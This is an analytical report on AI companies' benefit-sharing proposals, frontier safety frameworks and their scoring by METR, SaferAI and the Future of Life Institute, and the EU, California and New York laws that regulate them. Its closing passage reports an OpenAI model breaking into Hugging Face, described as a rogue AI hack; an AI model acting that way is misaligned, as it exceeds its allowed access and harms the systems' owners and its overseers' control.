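OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers governments ideas for sharing the gains from AI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged these gains might end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI". One idea is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy on behalf of every citizen. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports broader ownership on the grounds that, as machines replace labour, wealth will go mostly to whoever owns the machines. Tech Policy Press criticises the fund's mechanisms as vague.

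A more definite version emerged in July, when The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported early talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. Other AI companies would contribute similar stakes to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 per American. A 5% yearly payout on that stake would give each person about $6. The payments could grow with the company, but only Americans would receive them, while OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. The talks had produced no agreement by then, and a deal would probably need approval from Congress.

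OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). A listing would let more people buy shares, but it wouldn't help those with no savings to invest.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The share would rise with profits, as in an income tax, with brackets set as fractions of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

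The brackets in this example are invented. Gross world product is $100 trillion, and a company makes a profit of $3 trillion.

| Invented bracket | Profit in the bracket | Share given away | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5% of gross world product | $500 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.5% to 2% | $1,500 billion | 10% | $150 billion |
| Above 2% | $1,000 billion | 40% | $400 billion |

The company would give away $550 billion, about 18% of its profit, and would always keep most of any extra dollar it earned. O'Keefe and colleagues' own provisional brackets take nothing from profit up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above 10%. Under these brackets, the same company would owe $409 billion.

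Promising to share windfall profits costs a company little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion in yearly profits by 2060, the promise would have an expected cost of about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argue that American courts would probably allow such a promise, because courts judge a company's decisions by what it could expect at the time. But if the chance of a windfall rose to 30%, the expected cost would be 30 times as high, so companies have less reason to sign as AGI gets closer.

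The clause might also make a race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which every company signs, so each competes for a smaller prize. In the earlier example of two developers, one that proceeded alone won 80 units of the market and could expect 50 overall, compared with 40 if both waited. If it had to donate half of its winnings above 50, it could expect only 35, so it would do better to wait if it trusted the other to wait too. This assumes that it places no value on the donated money.

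Enforcement is the hardest part. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could use loopholes or creative accounting, or refuse to pay. In the invented example, the company could pay $1 trillion for computing power to an affiliate that hadn't signed. Its reported profit would fall to $2 trillion and its donation to $150 billion. A good contract would count affiliates' profits and give an independent body the right to inspect the accounts and sue. It would also have to stop the company and its investors from cancelling the clause between themselves, a risk shown by OpenAI's cap. Even then, a company earning 3% of the world's output might have more influence than the government whose courts would have to enforce the contract.

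Governments could instead tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. But a company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money paid under it could go to people in any country.

### What OpenAI has done about a public say

OpenAI has tried several ways of collecting the public's views. In 2023, it offered ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods of deciding what rules AI should follow. In 2025, it surveyed about 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and changed some of its rules in response. In 2026, it invited comments on its industrial policy ideas, received more than 400, and offered research grants to develop the ideas further.

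These efforts may have improved OpenAI's decisions, but they were all advisory. None of them let the public decide when to release a model, whether to remove the profit cap or how fast to build AGI.

An open call for comments also attracts people with strong opinions. If 80% of the public supports a policy, but 1% of supporters write in and 5% of opponents do, most comments will come from opponents. Seger and colleagues describe a better method, where organisers choose a representative group by lot and give it access to experts before it makes recommendations. Meta has used something like this for difficult policy questions.

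OpenAI could reply that elected governments already provide the democratic process. The American Bazaar reports that in June, OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 because the White House wanted only government-approved partners to have access at first. The delay limited access, but an elected government had a say. However, a private request from officials is very different from a public decision, and The Decoder questions how democratic the process can be when AI laboratories spend millions on political lobbying.

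### Why thresholds are harder to set here

There are many ways to measure concentration. Competition authorities add up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Four companies with 25% each score 2,500, while one with 70% and three with 10% each score 5,200. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Economists also track workers' share of national income and how unequally income and wealth are distributed.

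These are much harder to turn into thresholds that limit a developer. Nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help a novice make a biological weapon, but people disagree about how much inequality is too much. A developer can test a model for dangerous knowledge before release, but nobody can measure its effect on wages until businesses have used it for some time. Even then, a fall in wages might be due to a recession or another company's model. Google DeepMind leaves structural risks largely to others for much the same reason.

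Some thresholds don't require anyone to establish what caused a job loss. OpenAI's policy paper suggests safety nets that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). If a government raised unemployment benefits whenever unemployment passed 7%, for example, people would get help whether they had lost their jobs to AI or to a recession. But such a rule would bind the government rather than OpenAI.

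The five-part test gives very different results for the promises:

| Promise | Trigger | Required action | Measure | Decider and checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A personal AGI for everyone | None | Provide it, at an unstated price and quality | None | OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI's 2019 profit cap | An investor's return reaches the cap | Pass the excess to the non-profit | Multiple of the investment | Directors without a financial stake voted on payouts | Contractual, until OpenAI removed the cap |
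| The foundation's $25 billion | None | Fund health and AI resilience | Dollars spent | The foundation, with public tax filings | None stated |
| The foundation's warrant | Share price up more than tenfold after 15 years | Issue more shares to the foundation | Share price | The foundation and the company, whose boards overlap | Contractual |
| Democratic decisions about AI | A "key" decision, undefined | Use a democratic process, unspecified | None | OpenAI | None |
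| Windfall Clause | Profits pass a set share of gross world product | Donate part of them | The agreed brackets | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

The promises about money are the strongest because accountants can check them. OpenAI could make the others easier to check by promising actions within its own control instead of outcomes for society. For example, it could guarantee free users a model no more than six months behind its best one, with published exceptions for dangerous abilities. To give the public a say, it could put each major change to its principles before 200 people chosen by lot, and agree not to make the change for a year if two-thirds of them objected.

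## How do company frameworks compare when scored on the same criteria?

The simplest way to compare safety frameworks is to check which elements each one includes. METR did this in December 2025 for the twelve frameworks companies had published by then, using a list of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company carries out the policy | 12 |
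| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, include all nine. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI for businesses, includes four, partly because it focuses on different harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and so has less use for thresholds that mark the ability to cause a catastrophe.

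METR's count shows what companies agree a framework should cover. But a company gets the same credit for a vague sentence as for three pages of detail, so the count doesn't distinguish between the six companies whose frameworks include everything.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies in much more detail. They did the work for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risk, and took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions, which count equally:

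- Risk identification covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and step-by-step accounts of how each could cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the company's risk tolerance, and the measurable thresholds for abilities and safeguards that should follow from it.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, evidence that they are good enough, and monitoring after release.
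- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it and what the public learns.

Each framework is scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion. It earns 10% if it barely acknowledges the issue, 50% if it addresses the issue moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% only if its treatment is exemplary. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may". One researcher first scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked every score for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for each score.

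The study scored the frameworks available in October 2025. Overall scores originally ranged from 8% to 35%. After a 2026 revision, they range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not the February 2026 rewrite. The table gives the revised scores next to the number of METR's elements each framework includes.

| Company | METR's elements | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
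|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
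| Magic | 7 | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The six frameworks that include all nine elements score between 18% and 34%, so they differ mostly in how much the companies promise about each element. For example, METR lists xAI's framework as covering weight security, but Stelling and colleagues give it 0% for security measures because it states only that xAI has "implemented appropriate information security standards". They give Amazon 74% for nearly three pages that name particular encryption standards.

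A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, as the last row of the table shows. This is three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The gap is largest for governance, where the best practices add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap is mainly a failure to adopt existing practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. They think that analysis and evaluation, where the best practices add up to only 39%, may need methods that don't exist yet.

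This seems right about governance, because a company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint an auditor. But the ceiling may make improvement look easier than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) has the best score. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise strict rules, because it doesn't expect to have to follow them soon.

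### Where nearly every framework is weak

No company scores above 10% for having a process to find unlisted kinds of risk. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did better, with a workstream for adding new risk categories and an admission that the existing list was almost certainly incomplete. A few companies do more to find new risks after release. Meta, for example, planned workshops with experts to look for new ways its models could cause a catastrophe, but didn't say how often.

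Every company also scores below 25% for risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state a probability as well as a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. A developer that adopted this limit and then estimated a 3% chance would clearly have exceeded it. xAI comes fairly close, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but it refers only to a "non-trivial" risk of such an event, so a company could call a 1% chance trivial without breaking the commitment.

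None of the companies sets a firm numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as blocking 99% of harmful requests or keeping successful bypasses below 1% of attempts. Without one, a company can test its safeguards thoroughly and still decide afterwards what counts as a pass.

Within risk treatment, companies score lowest on protection against loss of control, with a median of 6%. OpenAI scores highest, at 30%, largely because it describes what a developer would need to show about a misaligned model. Most of the others describe research plans or nothing. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect honest uncertainty, since nobody has solved the problem. A company could still commit to a date or a level of ability by which it must have a solution, but none clearly does.

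Independent oversight is uneven across the twelve frameworks. Anthropic is the only company with an executive clearly dedicated to these risks, its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean technology company, score 90% for giving a board committee real authority, while nine companies score 10% or less. Seven frameworks include no internal audit of AI risk. G42 promises an external audit every year. Anthropic promised one about as often, but only to check whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. All twelve companies score zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

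### Promises that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points on several criteria. xAI's February 2025 draft framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, in August, said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then it had released Grok 4, which scored above the removed thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

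Google DeepMind's September 2025 changes were less dramatic but made its framework harder to check. The company had described one danger level for AI research as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, over the pace of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". It also stopped naming the three internal bodies that might review its decisions and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function".

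A company may have good reasons for such changes, and may apply stricter rules internally than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues object that neither company explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. They contrast this with Anthropic, which published long arguments for dropping its promise to pause. Such an explanation helps people judge the decision, though it doesn't restore the promise.

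### Seven reviewers and nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, using company publications, news reports, benchmark results and a survey sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

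| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
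| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

On the institute's scale, a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7, and the institute seems to round down. OpenAI therefore missed a C+ by 0.02 points and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. Differences this small don't mean much, and the institute itself gives OpenAI a C+ in one place in its text.

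Grades are lowest in existential safety, the domain closest to AGI. It measures how ready a company is for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute writes that no company exceeds a C-, but the highest grade on its scorecard is a D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a D and the other six failed. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which did better than the rest mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. That finding is harsh on Google DeepMind, which published a long technical plan in 2025, although the plan has no deadlines and depends heavily on research that may not succeed.

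Because the reviewers looked at conduct, they found problems that don't appear in the frameworks. None of the companies had run trials to test whether people could do more harm with its current flagship model than without it. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers didn't finish testing its model until after a period of broad use inside the company. The reviewers lowered Meta's governance score for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although its written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable.

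They also confirmed that xAI and Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions were not the only cases of companies weakening their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause near a danger threshold, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry.

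### How the same company can earn a B- and 34%

The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, worth 2.7 out of a possible 4.3 points (63%), but Stelling and colleagues gave it only about a third of the available marks. The two results look contradictory, especially because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this domain. However, the institute's own reviewers did all the grading.

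One explanation is that they read different documents. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The institute's reviewers had version 3.2, from April 2026, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote to meet new laws. The newer policy dropped the promise to pause but added regular risk reports, and the compliance document defines large-scale harm in numbers.

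However, different framework versions can't be the main reason, because both groups scored the same version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and their results are just as far apart. OpenAI scored 33% in one study and a C+, or 53% of the maximum, in the other.

The scoring method explains more. Stelling and colleagues wanted to measure the distance between AI companies and mature industries, so they set a standard that they didn't expect anyone to meet yet and gave a zero for each missing item. A framework that earned 75% on 30 criteria and nothing on the other 35 would average about 35% if all the criteria counted equally. A reviewer who thought the 30 included most of what matters could reasonably give the same framework a B.

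The order of the companies is therefore more informative than the level of their scores. A score of 34% is not a failing grade, and a B- does not show that Anthropic's framework is nearly good enough. Among the five companies whose published frameworks appear in both studies, both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. The rankings differ only on Google DeepMind and Meta, which are one point apart in the SaferAI study. In that study, Meta gained credit for describing how disasters might unfold, and Google DeepMind lost credit for using the word "may".

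### Changing the weights

Overall rankings also depend on how much each domain counts. The institute gives its six domains equal weight, but a reader interested only in how well companies prepare for future dangers might leave out Current Harms. That domain covers benchmark results, user privacy, military use and incidents in which products have hurt people.

The table shows the ranking recalculated from the published letter grades, with and without the Current Harms domain. For example, xAI has one D-, two Ds and three Fs, which make 0.7 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.7 points, or an average of 0.45 over six domains. One of the Fs is in Current Harms, so without that domain xAI has the same 2.7 points over five domains, an average of 0.54.

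| Company | Six domains, equal weight | Rank | Without Current Harms | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 1 | 2.52 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | 2.12 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 3 | 1.94 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 4 | 1.12 | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 5 | 0.48 | 6 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 6 | 0.34 | 7 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 7 | 0.54 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 8 | 0.14 | 8= |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 9 | 0.14 | 8= |

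The recalculated scores are lower than the institute's because they are based on letter grades, which had already been rounded down slightly. The rounding also moves Alibaba Cloud just ahead of Z.ai, which beat it by 0.01 in the official ranking.

Without the Current Harms domain, xAI rises from seventh to fifth because the score no longer counts its worst behaviour, which included Grok producing sexualised images of people, some of them minors. Leaving the domain out might make sense for a study of preparations for AGI, but it would be a strange way to decide which company is more responsible.

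The top of the ranking depends much less on the weights. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as Meta's, so changing the weights could produce ties among these four but could not reverse their order. On the unrounded scores, OpenAI was slightly ahead of Anthropic in Risk Assessment, so a very heavy weight on that domain could put OpenAI first. Meta's fourth place is less secure, because Alibaba Cloud would pass it if Current Harms counted for more than about 39% of the total.

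Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the SaferAI study depends on how the four dimensions are weighted. Anthropic scores higher only on risk governance and risk treatment, while OpenAI leads on the other two. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total score instead of 25%, with the other three dimensions still weighted equally, OpenAI would come first.

### Paper, practice and missing information

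Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written in their frameworks. This stops large companies from gaining an advantage just by publishing more research, but it rewards good drafting. A company with strict private rules would score badly if its framework were vague, while a detailed framework would score well even if nobody followed it. xAI, for example, had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

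The criteria also measure whether a promise exists, not whether it is wise. A capability threshold can earn a high score even if a model would become dangerous long before reaching it, and an audit can earn a high score even if the auditor is incompetent.

The institute's reviewers had more evidence about conduct, but most of it still came from the companies, and the institute had to assume that official reports were true. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights, so the institute couldn't assess this. Much depends on preventing theft of the weights, so a company could earn a good overall grade despite a serious weakness that no reviewer knew about.

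Companies that publish little are harder to score. Some reviewers thought there was too little evidence to judge whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there. The lack of reports could mean that staff have nothing to complain about or that they are afraid to complain. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and they took the top five places. Answering may have helped their grades, but companies with better practices also have more reason to answer.

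Both studies predate OpenAI's pause in August 2026 and its decision to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, so their scores for OpenAI are of limited use for judging what the company does now.

### The judges' discretion and views

Stelling and colleagues explain every score, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total. They admit that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp. The institute quotes its reviewers but keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether an average of 2.0 means that everyone gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F.

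Discretion also makes it hard to compare editions. xAI fell from a D in the previous edition (December 2025) to an F, but the institute had since added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Both indicators are in Current Harms, one of the three domains in which xAI got an F, so some of the fall may come from a change in what the institute measured.

The institute's views on AI risk affect what it counts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share that concern. One of the institute's ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which a company trying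 to build superintelligence could hardly do. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped write G42's framework, which came third. Its help may simply have made the framework better, but it also likely made the framework fit SaferAI's criteria. Without the governance dimension, G42 would fall to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

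The scores still have some value. Some companies leave out a numerical risk tolerance or an internal auditor, which isn't a product of either organisation's views, and anyone can check this by reading the frameworks. But the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators.

### How the companies responded

After the December 2025 edition of the index came out, Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". OpenAI said it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards, according to The American Bazaar. None of the companies disputed a particular grade in these replies, so the replies don't help show whether the reviewers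 were right.

Mistral made a more serious objection to the 2026 edition, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Mistral's customers decide how to adapt and use its models and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral argued that independent scrutiny of open models is also a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One rewards developers for stopping users from training a model's safeguards away, which is very difficult once anyone can download the weights. But open weights don't prevent a company from testing a model before release, protecting whistleblowers or publishing a safety framework. Mistral agreed to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, but hadn't done so by the summer of 2026. A company like Mistral arguably has more reason to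 have one, because it can't withdraw a released model that turns out to be dangerous.

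## How do company frameworks compare with laws and public agreements?

Governments first asked companies to commit to safety frameworks voluntarily, and have since made parts of them compulsory. A company that breaks a law can lose money or access to a market, whereas a poor score on a safety index embarrasses it.

### The promise made in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If no safeguards could do this for a model, the company would not develop or deploy it. The signatories also promised to use outside testers, protect unreleased model weights and share information with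 governments.

The Seoul summit probably prompted most of the frameworks that now exist. Of the twelve that METR counted in December 2025, nine were published after the summit. But eight of the twenty signatories still had not published a framework ten months after the deadline, and the commitments include no penalty for missing it.

The promise not to develop a dangerous model is also weaker than it looks. Several signatories have since weakened their own pledges to pause, but it is hard to show that this broke the Seoul commitments, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them even after crossing them.

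### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act is legally binding. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how to do these things, which the Act doesn't do in any detail. Its chapter on safety and security has ten commitments. A company that signs must write a safety framework and examine at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must define levels of risk in measurable terms, decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and report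 on the model to the Commission's AI Office. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed or the company can't find anyone qualified. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

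On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No other instrument described here gives a public authority so much power over a developer, though after four months there is little evidence of how the Commission will use it.

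The code still lets companies choose their own standard for acceptable risk, although they have to justify it to the AI Office. The public also learns less than the regulator, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. For example, Mistral had published no framework by the summer of 2026, but it may have given one to the AI Office.

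### California and New York write the company's own promises into law

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one the state later passed. He then convened experts to propose a framework for regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). This led to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

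California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces unofficially in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from models used only inside the company.

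The act requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and lets the state's attorney general sue a developer that fails to follow it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still decides what to promise, because the act doesn't set a threshold or specify a safeguard.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this design in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The study proposes that companies, which have most of the expertise, design the safety measures and disclose their evidence, while the government checks the companies' claims.

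Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" when several companies have already reported higher biological risks from their models. The objection is partly right. SB 53 goes beyond transparency by allowing penalties for companies that break their commitments, but it allows none for promising too little. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the related point that much of the act codifies what major companies already claim to do. Codification helps mainly by requiring less careful competitors to do something similar.

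The government's ability to check is also limited, because the act gives no official the right to test a model or inspect a laboratory. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite brought the act much closer to California's SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The table compares SB 53 with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

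| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule that the regulator accepts |
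| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

New York's new office may matter more than the state's higher penalties. Large developers must file a statement with the office before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and they pay its running costs. The office can also require more information from them without a new law.

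Other states are following. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

### If a company weakens its framework

Suppose a large developer has promised not to release a model until its safeguards block 99% of harmful requests in a fixed test. The safeguards on its new model block only 96%, and a rival is about to launch.

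| What the developer does | Under the state laws | In the EU, if it has signed the code |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model and leaves the promise in place | Breaks its own framework and risks a penalty | Breaks its own framework, and the Commission can fine it or restrict the model if it has broken the Act |
| Lowers the promise to 95%, then releases the model | Must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Must send the new text to the AI Office within five business days, and the Commission can still judge the safeguards inadequate |
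| Replaces the figure with "appropriate safeguards" | Must publish and justify the change, and will find the new promise much harder to break | Must still define its levels of risk in measurable terms |

The 30 days start when a developer changes its framework, so one that weakened a promise on 1 March and released the model on 2 March might not have to publish the new wording until 31 March. The statutes are unclear about which version binds the developer until then. A prosecutor could argue that a developer has to comply with the framework on its website until it publishes another.

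The release also creates some evidence, because the developer has to publish a report by 2 March that summarises its risk assessments, their results and what else it did to follow its framework. If the developer implied that the model had met the 99% standard, it could be liable for a materially misleading statement.

A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must now give a reason. This is an improvement on 2025, when xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks without explaining why. However, neither state gives anyone the power to reject a bad reason. The framework must still describe the developer's approach to all ten matters, so the developer can't drop a subject entirely, but it can say very little about any of them.

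The state laws may encourage vagueness, because an attorney general can hold a company to a specific figure such as 99% in court much more easily than to a promise of "appropriate safeguards". New York's requirement of detail should help, if its regulator enforces it. The EU depends less on the company's wording because the Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce the risks, so a weak framework can be evidence of a violation.

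The penalties differ even more. Suppose the developer has yearly revenue of $20 billion and would lose $100 million by delaying its model for a month. California's maximum penalty for a single violation would be $1 million, so the developer would save money by breaking its promise even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so the developer would do better to wait if it thought the chance of the full fine was more than about one in six. In California, bad publicity and private lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents than the penalty.

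OpenAI and Anthropic keep their stronger promises in documents separate from the frameworks they wrote for the law. A company that does this could argue that only its legal framework is enforceable, but SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the older policies seem to fit that definition. The act also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore break the law, unless its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

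### Incidents and people the state laws leave out

SB 53 didn't cover the most prominent AI safety incident of its first year, an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, calls the omission a mistake.

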